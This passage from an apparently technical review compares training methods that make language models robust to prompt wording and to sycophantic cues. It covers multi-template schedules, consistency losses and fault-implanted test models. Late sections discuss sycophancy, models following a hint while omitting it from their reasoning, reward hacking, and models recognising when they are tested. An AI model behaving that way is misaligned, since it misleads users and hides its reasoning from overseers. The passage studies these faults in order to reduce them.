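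Some of the reduction in local variance comes from answers that are never fully right, because a wrong answer can reach Sadrieh's threshold for a solvable question, 0.375, by sharing enough words with the right one. If a question counts as solvable only when an answer matches exactly under at least one template, merging still reduces local variance by 25% to 35%, compared with nearly half under the original threshold. When the models rank the options, the reduction is only 11% at most.

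The advantage mostly disappears on the models trained with LoRA. The two methods made no real difference on Qwen3-8B. On Llama3.1-8B, they beat the plain average but did only about as well as one template per batch. A method with an added consistency loss did better still. Sadrieh attributes this to LoRA, because other researchers have found that separately trained LoRA updates lie in different subspaces and do not combine well parameter by parameter.

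That explanation fits merging separate models better than it fits this case. All the gradients here belong to the same LoRA matrices at the same moment in training, so their entries correspond. The larger models also had much less local variance to remove, and merging on Llama3.1-8B used a higher learning rate than the plain average did. To separate the effect of LoRA from that of size, researchers would have to train all the weights of an 8-billion-parameter model or use LoRA on a small one.

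### One template per batch or full shuffling?

The two works give different advice on how to arrange the training data. Sadrieh and Štefánik find that using one template per batch most reliably raises the worst-template score, though they also consider full shuffling reasonable. The thesis recommends full shuffling, which has the higher average on three of the four models. The table shows the score with one template per batch minus the score with full shuffling, in Rouge-L points (hundredths).

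| Model | Average, paper | Average, thesis | Worst template, paper | Worst template, thesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | +0.9 | −0.8 | +4.3 | −2.5 |
| Llama3.2-1B | +0.3 | +1.8 | +5.3 | +6.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | −1.5 | −1.9 | −2.3 | −1.8 |
| Llama3.1-8B | +0.3 | −0.9 | +3.5 | +0.4 |

The works disagree partly about whether to aim for a high average score or a high worst-template score. The thesis bases its advice mainly on average scores, while its worst-template scores favor one template per batch in two cases and full shuffling in the other two. The works agree that one template per batch is better for Llama3.2-1B and that full shuffling is better for Qwen3-8B. They contradict each other most clearly on Qwen3-0.6B, where they favor opposite methods on both measures.

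For these methods, the paper trained on every usable template from all 48 datasets, while the thesis's main runs used only templates with the same expected answer text, which left 38 datasets. Templates that expect different answers probably conflict more, so keeping them in separate batches might help more in the paper's setup. The paper also tried full shuffling on the restricted templates, and the score was almost the same as with all of them. There is no matching run for one template per batch, so this explanation is untested.

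The point at which training stops could also matter. In the thesis, each run ended early if it stopped improving, and its best checkpoint (saved version) was kept. In the paper's measurements on Llama3.1-8B, the validation score with one template per batch moved between 55 and 64 with no clear trend, while the score with full shuffling stayed between 64 and 68. Using one template per batch can therefore look good or bad depending on which checkpoint researchers test.

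Chance may explain as much as either of these. Both works tested fully shuffled training of Llama3.2-1B on all templates, and the worst-template score was 0.310 in the paper and 0.375 in the thesis, a difference of 6.5 points, which is larger than any in the table. The paper tested one extra template each for COPA, RTE and WiC, and a bad template lowers the worst score. But to explain the whole difference, the extra templates would have to lower the worst scores on those datasets by about 24 points on average. The significance tests in both works account for the choice of test questions but not for the randomness of training, which can only be measured by repeating the training runs.

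The two works are also not independent. Sadrieh wrote the thesis and is the first author of the paper, while Štefánik supervised the thesis and co-wrote the paper. The works share most of their data and all four models, none of which has more than 8 billion parameters. Findings they share, such as the benefit of several templates for small models, have yet to be confirmed by another group or on larger models. Until someone repeats the comparison with several runs per method, a developer has little reason to prefer either schedule, and full shuffling is simpler to set up.

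## Do extra training objectives for invariance help?

Besides training on many wordings, a developer can add an objective that compares the model's answers, or its internal representations, across equivalent prompts.

### Penalising different answers

Prompt Perturbation Consistency Learning (PPCL), which Qiang and colleagues introduced in 2024, trains on a prompt and a perturbed version of it at the same time. Its loss has three terms:

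$$\mathcal{L}=\lambda_1\mathcal{L}_{\text{original}}+\lambda_2\mathcal{L}_{\text{perturbed}}+\lambda_3\,\text{JS}(p,q)$$

The first two are the usual cross-entropy losses, which fall as the right answer becomes more probable. The third is a consistency loss. It uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are:

$$\text{JS}(p,q)=\tfrac12\sum_i p_i\ln\frac{p_i}{m_i}+\tfrac12\sum_i q_i\ln\frac{q_i}{m_i},\qquad m=\tfrac12(p+q)$$

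Here *p* and *q* are the model's output distributions for the two prompts, averaged over the tokens of the answer.

Suppose that the model gives the tall person a probability of 0.6 and the whispering couple 0.4 when the prompt uses "Select the most plausible cause:", but 0.2 and 0.8 when it uses "because... Choose between:". The midpoint *m* is 0.4 and 0.6. The first sum is 0.6 ln(0.6/0.4) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.6) = 0.081, and the second is 0.2 ln(0.2/0.4) + 0.8 ln(0.8/0.6) = 0.092. The penalty is half their total, 0.086. It would be 0 if the two distributions were identical and 0.69 if each put all its probability on a different answer.

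The penalty doesn't depend on which answer is right, so it would also be 0 if both templates gave the tall person a probability of 0.2. In the example, it pulls the worse template's 0.2 up but also pulls the better template's 0.6 down, which works against the cross-entropy. If the loss averages the two cross-entropies and gives the penalty a weight of 1, the penalty cancels about half of the upward push on the better template and adds about a fifth to the push on the worse one.

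The cross-entropy and the penalty are both lowest when the model is certain of the right answer under every template. On questions the model can learn to answer, cross-entropy alone therefore leads to agreement across templates, and the penalty adds little.

According to *Flip-Flop Consistency* (Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues, 2025), PPCL's original tests used synonyms, paraphrases and similar-sounding phrases, and the method recovered much of the performance that models lost from these wording changes.

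### Penalising different representations

CoIN (contrastive instruction tuning), by Yan and colleagues (2024), works on the model's hidden states. Each training group contains four prompts with their correct answers:

- The **anchor** is one question in one template.
- The **positive** is the same question in a second template.
- The first **negative** is a different question, with a different answer, in the anchor's template.
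- The second negative is that different question in a third template.

If *h* is the anchor's hidden state, $h^+$ the positive's and $h^-$ a negative's, the contrastive loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{con}}=-\ln\frac{e^{\text{sim}(h,h^+)/\tau}}{e^{\text{sim}(h,h^+)/\tau}+\sum_{h^-}e^{\text{sim}(h,h^-)/\tau}}$$

where sim is cosine similarity and τ, set to 0.05, controls how sharply the loss reacts to differences in similarity. If the positive has a similarity of 0.9 to the anchor and the negatives have 0.8 and 0.7, the loss is 0.14. If the positive has only 0.8 and the negative in the anchor's template has 0.9, the loss is 2.14. That second case is a realistic one, since Sadrieh cites evidence that models group prompts by shared words more than by meaning.

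CoIN multiplies the contrastive loss by 1,000 and caps the result at the size of the cross-entropy loss. The two terms are therefore about equal in size until the contrastive loss is almost zero.

Yan and colleagues trained on paraphrases and tested on a wider range of changes, including typos, word substitutions, random text after the instruction and paraphrases in other languages. According to Hejabi and colleagues, accuracy was 2.5% higher on average than with further instruction tuning alone.

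### The 2026 retest

Sadrieh and Štefánik included both methods in their comparison of ways to train on many wordings, using the same four models and unfamiliar test tasks. PPCL and CoIN can use only templates that share the same expected answer text, so the fairest baseline is full shuffling restricted to those templates. Each cell gives the average Rouge-L score, then the score with the worst template.

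| Method | Qwen3-0.6B | Llama3.2-1B | Qwen3-8B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full shuffling, same templates | 0.549 / 0.416 | 0.531 / 0.311 | 0.663 / 0.477 | 0.634 / 0.473 |
| One template per batch, all templates | 0.563 / 0.449 | 0.534 / 0.363 | 0.653 / 0.462 | 0.645 / 0.493 |
| PPCL | 0.521 / 0.368 | 0.531 / 0.316 | 0.659 / 0.480 | 0.649 / 0.470 |
| CoIN | 0.529 / 0.392 | 0.511 / 0.302 | 0.673 / 0.480 | 0.643 / 0.530 |

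Neither objective is worth using on the small models, where training with one template per batch beats both by five to eight points on the worst template. On the large models, the objectives mostly match plain shuffling and sometimes do slightly better.

CoIN has the highest average of any trained method on Qwen3-8B, half a point above full shuffling on all templates. On Llama3.1-8B, it is the only multi-template method whose worst-template score exceeds the 0.519 from ordinary single-template training. When Llama3.1-8B ranks listed options, PPCL does best, with an average accuracy of 58.7% and a worst-template accuracy of 48.7%. Full shuffling on all templates reaches 56.4% and 45.6%.

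These exceptions come from single training runs. CoIN's 5.7-point lead over full shuffling on the same templates is smaller than the 6.5-point gap between the two fully shuffled runs of Llama3.2-1B. PPCL's advantage on Llama3.2-1B is a little more credible, because in the thesis the consistency loss also did well on local variance with that model.

More tuning might have helped the extra objectives. Sadrieh and Štefánik chose a separate learning rate for every model and loss, but they tuned PPCL's penalty weight only on the two small models and used Yan and colleagues' settings for CoIN unchanged. On Qwen3-0.6B, raising the PPCL weight from 0.1 to 10 increased the worst-template score from 0.349 to 0.367 but lowered the average from 0.509 to 0.495. At a weight of 100, the worst-template score fell to 0.110. These results don't suggest that any setting would have made PPCL clearly better than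 plain training.

### What the objectives changed inside the models

Sadrieh and Štefánik also checked whether each method had changed the quantity it penalises. For CoIN, they measured how similar the hidden states were for the same question in different templates, then subtracted the similarity for different questions. A larger difference means the model groups prompts by question more than by template.

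They measured it at two points. At the last token of the answer, which is where CoIN applies its loss in training, the difference was 0.74 to 0.79 for CoIN and at most 0.063 for every other method. At the last token of the prompt, before any answer is visible, it was quite another picture:

| Method | Qwen3-0.6B | Llama3.2-1B | Qwen3-8B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full shuffling | 0.063 | 0.242 | 0.021 | 0.132 |
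| One template per batch | 0.056 | 0.260 | 0.022 | 0.122 |
| CoIN | 0.076 | 0.210 | 0.051 | 0.123 |

CoIN has a small lead on the Qwen models and none on the Llama models. A training shortcut likely limits the gain. The anchor and the positive end with the same answer, while both negatives end with a different one, so a model can lower the loss by representing the answer it has just read, without learning anything about the prompts. That doesn't help in use, when the model has only the prompt as it starts to answer.

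On Qwen3-8B, CoIN more than doubled the separation at the end of the prompt and got its best average score. It also had higher separation on Qwen3-0.6B, but did worse than plain training there.

The PPCL results are Jensen–Shannon divergences between templates, measured on the first token of the answer, so lower is more consistent. "Familiar" means new questions from the training datasets, and "new" means the unseen tasks. PPCL also puts all templates of a question in one batch, so the middle row shows roughly what happens without the penalty.

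| Training | Tasks | Qwen3-0.6B | Llama3.2-1B | Qwen3-8B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One template per dataset | Familiar | 0.126 | 0.109 | 0.145 | 0.114 |
| | New | 0.096 | 0.070 | 0.090 | 0.085 |
| All templates in one batch | Familiar | 0.030 | 0.026 | 0.063 | 0.025 |
| | New | 0.080 | 0.081 | 0.070 | 0.058 |
| PPCL | Familiar | 0.036 | 0.024 | 0.056 | 0.021 |
| | New | 0.102 | 0.088 | 0.069 | 0.062 |

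On familiar tasks, almost all of the improvement comes from training on several templates, and PPCL's penalty adds little. On new tasks, three of the four models are less consistent when trained with PPCL than when trained on the same kind of batch without the penalty.

Sadrieh and Štefánik argue that poor tuning can't be the whole explanation, because each objective changed the quantity it penalises. This argument is convincing for CoIN but less so for PPCL, which did not reach the lowest divergence on familiar tasks in either Qwen model.

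Sadrieh also measured divergence over the whole answer, but warns that this makes every method look better than it is. At each step the model is given the correct answer so far, even if it would have written something else. In the movie-screen question, once the model is given "A", it predicts "tall person was sitting in front of me" under any template. If the templates disagree only on the first of nine tokens, averaging over the answer reduces the 0.086 in the earlier example to about 0.01, even though the model would pick different people depending on the template.

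### Why a lower penalty need not transfer

A training penalty is an average over the training prompts. A model can lower it by learning what makes two requests equivalent, which would also help with requests it has never seen, or by learning how to answer its training tasks separately for each template. The penalty is equally low in both cases, so training favors the general solution only if it is easier to learn.

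For example, a model might learn from thousands of pairs that "Do these sentences mean the same?" and "Is the second a restatement of the first?" should get the same answer. That lowers the penalty on paraphrase detection, but it doesn't specifically teach the model to treat "Select the most plausible cause:" and "because... Choose between:" alike.

Low divergence can also come from uncertainty. If a model spreads its probability widely under every template, its output distributions will be similar but not useful. Among the Llama3.2-1B models, the one trained on a single template had the lowest divergence on new tasks, but its worst-template score was the lowest of all the trained models.

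Invariance to small changes might be easier to learn than invariance to new templates, because "moive" is a misspelling of "movie" in every task. This could be why representation alignment helped when Agrawal and colleagues tested it on damaged instructions.

### Agreement without labels

Flip-Flop Consistency gives a more favourable result on transfer. It needs several templates per question but no correct answers, because it uses the model's own majority vote as the target. For each training question, it works like this:

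1. The model answers under every template. If no answer wins more than half of the votes, the method skips the question.
2. A cross-entropy loss trains the model to give the majority answer under every template.
3. The method picks out the templates under which the model chose the majority answer most confidently. It pulls the distributions for the other templates towards the average of this group.
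4. A Jensen–Shannon penalty also brings the confident templates closer to one another.

If all the templates already agree confidently, only the second and fourth steps apply.

Like voting at inference time, this method depends on the majority answer usually being right. The majority answer to the movie-screen question is wrong, so the method would train the model to pick the whispering couple under all seven templates.

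Hejabi and colleagues tested it on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, using LoRA and the same 11 datasets that the 2026 retest uses as unseen tasks. They measured consistency as agreement, the chance that two randomly chosen templates lead to the same answer. If four templates lead to one answer and three to another, agreement is 18/42, or 43%. They measured accuracy with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. The table shows average changes from the original model, in points.

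| Method | Agreement | F1 | Standard deviation of F1 across templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swarm distillation | −0.4 | +1.4 | −0.5 |
| Majority answer only (step 2) | +11.7 | +8.4 | −3.1 |
| Full Flip-Flop Consistency | +11.6 | +8.9 | −3.3 |

Swarm distillation, from *Prompt Consistency for Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (2022), trains a model to match its outputs across pairs of templates, whether or not either output is right. Training on the majority answer works far better and produces nearly all of the gain. Also pulling the output distributions together adds half a point of F1 and doesn't improve agreement. As with PPCL, giving the model an answer to learn matters much more than comparing its outputs in the loss.

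The gains were large where the vote was reliable. F1 rose from 35 to 70 on HellaSwag and from 82 to 91 on COPA. On WiC, where the original model performed poorly, agreement rose from 85% to 87% but F1 fell from 11.5 to 10.0.

A good part of the improvement carried over to other tasks when Hejabi and colleagues trained on each of eight datasets and tested on the other ten. Agreement rose in 64 of the 80 combinations and F1 in 74. On average, agreement rose by 7.5 points, compared with 15 points when the model was trained and tested on the same one of the eight datasets.

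These results look better than those for PPCL, but the comparisons differ. Hejabi and colleagues compare their model with one that had no further training, whereas PPCL was compared with training on the same templates. They don't include a baseline of ordinary multi-template training with correct labels. Their model had also already been instruction-tuned, it ranked listed answers instead of writing them, and some of the datasets are closely related, such as the three rounds of ANLI. A model that only became better at choosing between listed options would improve on most of these datasets.

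Another experiment tested new wordings of the same task. Hejabi and colleagues trained on the first five or ten templates of a dataset and tested on five others. Accuracy and agreement on the unseen templates generally rose with the number of training templates, apart from a small dip with ten templates on one of the ANLI datasets. For a company with one task and users who word their prompts unpredictably, this is more encouraging than the results on new tasks.

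The model's hidden states just before the answer also became more similar across templates of the same question on 10 of the 11 datasets, by 0.04 on average. On RTE and ANLI, the hidden states for questions with different answers stayed at least as far apart as before, so the model had not simply made all hidden states more similar.

### Perturbing hidden states

Unlike the methods so far, latent adversarial paraphrasing (LAP), proposed by Fu and Barez (2025) in *Same Question, Different Words*, doesn't need a supply of equivalent prompts. They compared user queries with ten paraphrases each and found that the worst paraphrase tended to lower the quality of Llama-2-13b-chat's response more when the model's hidden state was further from its state for the original query, though the correlation was only moderate (0.36). LAP moves the hidden state directly, as an unusual paraphrase might, and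 trains the model to respond well despite the change.

Training alternates between two loops. The inner loop freezes the weights and adds a vector δ to the hidden states at one layer. It makes δ as long as possible without changing the loss on the correct response by more than a small margin ε:

$$\max_\delta\lVert\delta\rVert\quad\text{subject to}\quad|\mathcal{L}_\delta-\mathcal{L}_0|\le\varepsilon$$

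$\mathcal{L}_0$ is the loss without the vector δ, and $\mathcal{L}_\delta$ is the loss with it. The outer loop then freezes δ and updates the weights to make the correct response more probable despite it. Some training examples skip both loops and are used for ordinary fine-tuning.

The limit on the loss is meant to preserve meaning, since a fair paraphrase should not make the right response much less likely. But a paraphrase that the model handles badly does make the right response much less likely, so the limit seems to exclude the most harmful cases, which the method is meant to address. Removing the limit still made the results worse, which suggests that unlimited perturbations are too unlike real paraphrases to be useful.

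Fu and Barez had GPT-4o-mini compare each response with one from GPT-4. The table gives the percentage of wins, first for the worst wording of each query and then averaged over wordings. The tests used 100 queries, or 40 for Llama-2-13B.

| Method | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Llama-2-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 1.4 / 15.4 | 0.0 / 12.6 | 0.0 / 13.2 |
| Paraphrases added to the training data | 1.8 / 13.8 | 1.6 / 12.4 | 2.5 / 13.3 |
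| Consistency loss | 3.1 / 11.6 | 1.0 / 10.5 | 1.4 / 13.0 |
| Universal self-consistency | 1.0 / 15.2 | 1.9 / 12.3 | 1.8 / 14.8 |
| LAP | 2.0 / 15.5 | 1.6 / 14.1 | 4.0 / 14.1 |

Universal self-consistency is an inference-time method in which the model writes several drafts, four in this test, and chooses one. Unlike a majority vote, it also works for essays. It takes five calls per query, compared with one for LAP. LAP had the higher average on the two smaller models, and universal self-consistency had the higher average on the largest. Fu and Barez suggest that a more capable model is better at choosing among its own drafts.

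LAP's gains over ordinary fine-tuning on the worst wording, 0.5 to 4 points, are small for a test of this size. Two tables in the paper give different LAP scores for Llama-3-8B, 2.0 and 15.5 in one and 5.0 and 17.9 in the other, and this discrepancy is larger than most of the differences between methods. Even if wording made no difference, the worst of 11 responses would sometimes be poor. The same LAP model won 50% of the time with the best wording of each query, so most of the gap between the best and worst wordings remains.

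On Llama-3-8B, the consistency loss had the best result on the worst wording but the lowest average of the training methods.

### Correcting the shift without retraining

In *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*, Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026) ask whether a model can become robust without retraining the whole network. They start from the idea that the effects of random perturbations may not cancel out. Over many typos, the score a model gives an answer can shift in one direction on average, and a developer can estimate that shift and subtract it.

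Let $M(x)$ be the model's score for an answer before conversion to a probability, and δ a random perturbation. The shift and the corrected score are

$$f(x)=\mathbb{E}_\delta\left[M(x+\delta)-M(x)\right],\qquad M^*(x)=M(x)-b(x)$$

In the simplest version, *b* is a constant. In the more flexible version, it is a linear function of the features that enter the model's last layer, $b(x)=w\cdot x+\beta$. Ridge regression, a standard way of fitting a line that keeps the weights small, finds *w* and β in one calculation. Fitting them requires clean prompts and perturbed copies, but no correct answers. The method changes the model's final step and adds almost no computation per query.

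The model applies the same correction to clean prompts, which have no shift to remove, so correcting the full shift can cause new errors. Suppose a score above 0 means "yes". A clean "yes" question scores 2 and a clean "no" question scores −2, and typos lower every score by 3. The "yes" question with typos scores −1, which is wrong. Adding 3 to every score fixes it but raises the clean "no" question to 1, which is wrong. Adding 1.5 gives the right answer to both questions, with or without typos.

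Zhou and colleagues tested three base models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on classification tasks from the 52-task comparison by Seleznyov and colleagues, which also includes LoRA with a consistency loss. They kept only tasks where clean accuracy was at least 70% and perturbations lowered accuracy by more than 1%. The figures are for the linear correction, averaged over tasks.

| Perturbation | Model | Accuracy lost | Share of the loss recovered | Change on clean prompts |
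|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format | Llama 3.1 8B | 26% | 20% | −5% |
| Format | Olmo 3 7B | 17% | 68% | −4% |
| Format | Qwen3 8B | 18% | 93% | −3% |
| Typos, markup and hidden characters | Llama 3.1 8B | 21% | 66% | −16% |
| Typos, markup and hidden characters | Olmo 3 7B | 27% | 51% | −13% |
| Typos, markup and hidden characters | Qwen3 8B | 3% | 55% | −1% |

For Qwen, the correction works very well on format changes, including formats that weren't used to fit it. For Llama, the 20% is an average of very different results, and on some tasks the correction must have made the damage worse.

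The correction is worth using only if prompts are damaged often enough. With Llama and text perturbations, it raises accuracy on damaged prompts by about 14% of the clean score but lowers accuracy on clean prompts by 16%, so more than half of all prompts would have to be damaged for it to improve accuracy overall. With Qwen and format changes, about one in seven would be enough. Zhou and colleagues can soften the trade-off by adding a regression term that keeps the correction small on clean prompts.

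With the correction, Zhou and colleagues can also prove for more clean questions that at most a tenth of random perturbations will change a right answer. Under format changes, the share of questions with this guarantee rose from 9% to 56% for Qwen, but only from 8% to 17% for Llama.

For generated text, the method corrects hidden states inside the model instead of final scores. In a preliminary test on Qwen, text perturbations lowered the GSM8K score by 34 points, and a correction at an early layer recovered 63% to 69% of the loss. The same correction at layer 32 made the loss considerably larger, possibly because a typo's effects have by then spread in ways that a linear formula can't undo.

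This method has features of both training and calibration. It changes the model and requires access to the weights, but Zhou and colleagues fit a separate correction for each task, so a developer has to estimate the shift again for each new task.

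## Can training teach a model to ignore misleading cues?

Suppose a user adds "I think it was the couple" to the movie-screen question. Unlike a typo or a new template, this hint suggests an answer, but it gives no evidence about who blocked the screen. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to shift its answers towards what the user believes or prefers, even when the user is wrong.

*Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) describes several misleading cues besides user hints: a fake earlier answer attributed to the model, an irrelevant fact about one option, and a worked example that pairs the same question with a wrong answer.

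Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, define sycophancy as a failure of invariance. If *f* is the model's answer and *g* adds an opinion to the prompt *x*, the model should satisfy

$$f(g(x))=f(x)\quad\text{for all }x$$

One answer can't reveal a violation, because a model that picks the couple after the hint might have picked them anyway. Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, therefore measure how much more often the model gives the suggested answer when the hint is present:

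$$\text{hint effect}=P(\text{suggested answer}\mid\text{hint})-P(\text{suggested answer}\mid\text{no hint})$$

### Training on the model's own answers

Consistency training teaches a model to respond to a prompt containing an irrelevant cue as it does to the same prompt without the cue. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) tested two forms of this method in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*. In one of their examples, the clean prompt is "What is 2+2?" with the options "(A): 5" and "(B): 4". The prompt with the cue adds "I like answer A, but what do you think?" before the same question.

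The output form is bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), which Chua and colleagues introduced. The model first answers the clean prompt, say with "(B)". Fine-tuning then makes that same answer more probable after the prompt with the hint:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BCT}}=-\log p_\theta(y_{\text{clean}}\mid x_{\text{hint}})$$

The activation form, activation consistency training (ACT), matches hidden states instead. It records the original model's hidden states on the clean prompt and trains the model to reproduce them on the prompt with the hint:

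$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ACT}}=\mathbb{E}_{t,l}\,\big\lVert h_{\theta,t,l}(x_{\text{hint}})-h_{\text{original},t,l}(x_{\text{clean}})\big\rVert^2$$

The average runs over all layers *l* and all token positions *t* in the ending that both prompts share. In the example, this shared ending starts at "What is 2+2?" because the clean prompt doesn't contain the hint.

Neither form needs anyone to supply the right answer. The target is also fixed, whereas PPCL's penalty pulls both answers towards each other.

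Developers could save effort by training a new model on an older model's answers, but Irpan and colleagues see two risks. The developer's guidelines may have changed since those answers were generated, and a weaker model's answers may lower the new model's quality. When they trained Gemini 2.5 Flash on answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo, its accuracy on MMLU fell from 90% to 66%. This is an extreme case, since GPT-3.5 Turbo was much older and weaker. The harm was less consistent in experiments with answers from the previous generation of models.

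The table shows the main results. The first number in each cell is the percentage of MMLU questions on which the model avoided a wrong answer the user suggested. The second is its accuracy on MMLU without hints.

| Training | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 27B | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 27B | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.9 / 61.0 | 70.4 / 76.9 | 62.1 / 65.9 | 67.8 / 81.4 | 86.0 / 90.3 |
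| GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers | 61.8 / 52.8 | 70.3 / 77.3 | 64.0 / 65.3 | 73.0 / 79.7 | 81.4 / 66.4 |
| BCT | 61.7 / 61.6 | 80.0 / 78.7 | 74.0 / 66.0 | 79.5 / 82.3 | 89.2 / 89.1 |
| ACT | 64.0 / 58.6 | 82.4 / 77.7 | 73.3 / 66.5 | 80.1 / 83.3 | 86.7 / 87.8 |

On the Gemma models, BCT and ACT both raised resistance to hints by 10 to 15 points, usually with no loss of accuracy. The gains were much smaller on Gemini 2.5 Flash, the only commercial model in the test. BCT raised its resistance by 3.2 points and lowered its accuracy by 1.2 points. ACT raised its resistance by 0.7 points, which is within the margin of error, and lowered its accuracy by 2.5 points.

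Even a model that ignored the hints would score somewhat below 100%, since it would sometimes pick the suggested answer by mistake. If Gemini's errors without hints fall evenly on the three wrong options, it would avoid the suggested one about 97% of the time. BCT therefore closed roughly 3 points of an 11-point gap.

The same training also made models better at refusing harmful requests presented in a misleading way, and BCT generally helped more than ACT.

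### Removing the cue when the model is in use

Before training with ACT, Irpan and colleagues tried its inference-time equivalent on Gemma 2 2B. At every layer, they replaced the hidden states from the prompt containing the hint with those from the clean prompt. The model then avoided the suggested answer 86% of the time, compared with 49% without either method and 64% after ACT. By the calculation above, the most one could expect from this model is about 87%.

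Overwriting is more useful as a measure of what ACT could achieve than as a remedy, because it requires the clean prompt, and a system that has the clean prompt can answer it directly.

A rewriter could try to delete the hint from the prompt, much as self-denoising repairs a typo. Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, point out that this is difficult when the cue is spread across the text. A user can reveal a preferred answer through tone and detail without stating it. Voting over paraphrases is also unlikely to help if every paraphrase keeps the hint.

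A simpler remedy is to turn the user's statement into a question, such as changing "I think it was the couple" to "Was it the couple?". *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which this reduced sycophancy more than explicit instructions did. This method needs no access to the model's weights, but we can't tell from this result how it compares with consistency training.

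### Which part of the model to match

Gautam and colleagues compared BCT, ACT and two new training targets on five open models with 4 to 27 billion parameters. The first new target matches attention weights, which determine how much each token draws on the others. The second matches states inside the feed-forward blocks, which process each token separately.

The table gives averages over the five models. The opinion test measures how often a model sides with the user's stated views, and 50% would mean no sycophancy.

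| Training target | Hint effect, MMLU | Hint effect, held-out test | Opinion test | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 35.0 points | 28.9 points | 90% | 68.2% |
| Output (BCT) | 32.3 points | 23.6 points | 79% | 68.0% |
| Hidden states (ACT) | 0.4 points | 1.1 points | 80% | 68.1% |
| Attention weights | 2.7 points | 0.5 points | 84% | 68.8% |
| Feed-forward states | 3.5 points | 5.9 points | 84% | 67.9% |

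The three internal targets almost eliminated the effect of hints on multiple-choice questions, with little or no loss of accuracy. BCT hardly helped, which conflicts with Irpan and colleagues' finding that BCT and ACT did about equally well on two of the same models, Gemma 3 4B and 27B. The two groups trained different sets of weights on different amounts of data, so BCT's poor result may come from the training settings rather than the method.

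None of the methods did well on the opinion test. BCT has the lowest average only because Gemma 3 27B fell from 92% to 46%, while the average for the other four models fell from 90% to 88%. Training a model to ignore a suggested letter evidently does little to stop it agreeing with a user's opinions.

BCT did better when the cue was a whole conversation. Gautam and colleagues had a simulated user reject every answer for up to 20 turns, which leads Gemma models to write increasingly distressed replies. BCT almost eliminated the distress, while all three internal targets made it worse. The rejections have no counterpart in the clean prompt, so those methods have little to match. Training on one cue can also worsen the response to another. Training Gemma 3 27B against sycophancy with the feed-forward target raised its average frustration score in these conversations from 4.5 to 5.9 out of 10.

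### Following a hint without mentioning it

BCT trains a model on the entire answer to the clean prompt, and that answer never mentions a hint. Imran and colleagues therefore worried that a model might learn to leave the hint out of its reasoning but still follow it, which would make sycophancy harder to detect.

Their alternative, rate matching, trains only on how often the model gives the suggested answer. It samples 128 responses to each version of a question. If *p* is the rate of the suggested answer with the hint and $p_0$ the rate without it, each response to the prompt with the hint earns the reward

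$$r=-(p-p_0)(T-p)$$

where *T* is 1 if the response gives the suggested answer and 0 if not. Suppose the rates are 40% and 5%. A response that follows the hint earns −0.35 × 0.6 = −0.21, and one that doesn't earns +0.14. The reward doesn't depend on what the model writes about the hint.

Imran and colleagues tested both methods on Llama 3.1 8B and OpenAI's GPT OSS 20B. They counted how often responses mentioned the cue when it had changed the answer. BCT substantially reduced these mentions in both models, including for kinds of cue not used in training. Rate matching mostly preserved them, except for GPT OSS on the cue used in training.

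Rate matching and BCT reduced Llama's cue-following equally on five kinds of cue that were absent from training. Only rate matching reduced GPT OSS's average cue-following on these cues. Rate matching trained on 64 questions, whereas BCT needed at least 2,000, but rate matching takes far more computation per question because it samples 256 responses to each.

### Consistency as a general goal

Pres and colleagues want developers to make self-consistency a general goal of training. Ordinary training scores each response separately, so it can miss faults that only appear when one compares responses. Their framework scores pairs. It specifies a relation *R* between two prompts and a relation *S* that their answers should then have:

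$$\phi=\mathbf{1}[R\Rightarrow S]-1$$

The score is 0 if the answers are consistent and −1 if not. For sycophancy, *R* means that two prompts ask the same thing but reveal different user preferences, and *S* means that the answers have the same meaning. Other choices of *R* and *S* cover paraphrases or logical relations. For example, a model that blames the tall person should say no when asked whether the couple blocked the view.

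The main practical argument for consistency training is that judging whether two answers agree is often easier than writing a correct one. Language models can do much of this judging, so developers need fewer human labels. Pres and colleagues also hope that the training will generalise, as instruction fine-tuning did, to kinds of consistency it did not cover, but the PPCL results on new tasks are not encouraging.

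One objection is that a model could satisfy a consistency score by giving the same cautious reply to everything, so they would combine it with ordinary training for helpfulness. They accept that consistency might make a model too rigid for tasks that depend on context, and leave open how serious this problem would be. Another objection is that the framework just moves the difficulty to specifying *R* and *S*. They reply that such relations are easier to specify than good behaviour. This is convincing for deciding whether two answers agree, but less so for deciding which prompts ought to get the same answer.

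A more speculative worry is that strong pressure for consistency could lead a model to form a stable picture of itself, which might help it recognise when people are testing it. Pres and colleagues reply that a model that describes itself faithfully should be easier to oversee. But this reply depends on the model being honest, and they accept that consistent behaviour doesn't guarantee honesty.

### When training reinforces the fault

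Consistency training relies on the model behaving well without the cue. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested consistency training on models they had deliberately given faults. To create sycophancy, they trained models on conversations in which a user correctly states the greatest common divisor of two numbers and the model agrees. The resulting models also agreed with wrong claims, such as that the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18 is 8.

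ACT then raised the rate of sycophancy by 18.8 points on average, and only 10% of the runs showed a reduction. BCT raised it by 10.0 points, but this increase was not statistically significant. But both methods reduced reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how a task is scored. ACT lowered it by 55.2 points and BCT by 48.5.

Africa and Mani suggest that training for consistency strengthens stable habits and weakens erratic ones. As evidence, they show that answers from a small and a large model differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy. This evidence is indirect because it compares two models rather than one model's answers under different prompts.

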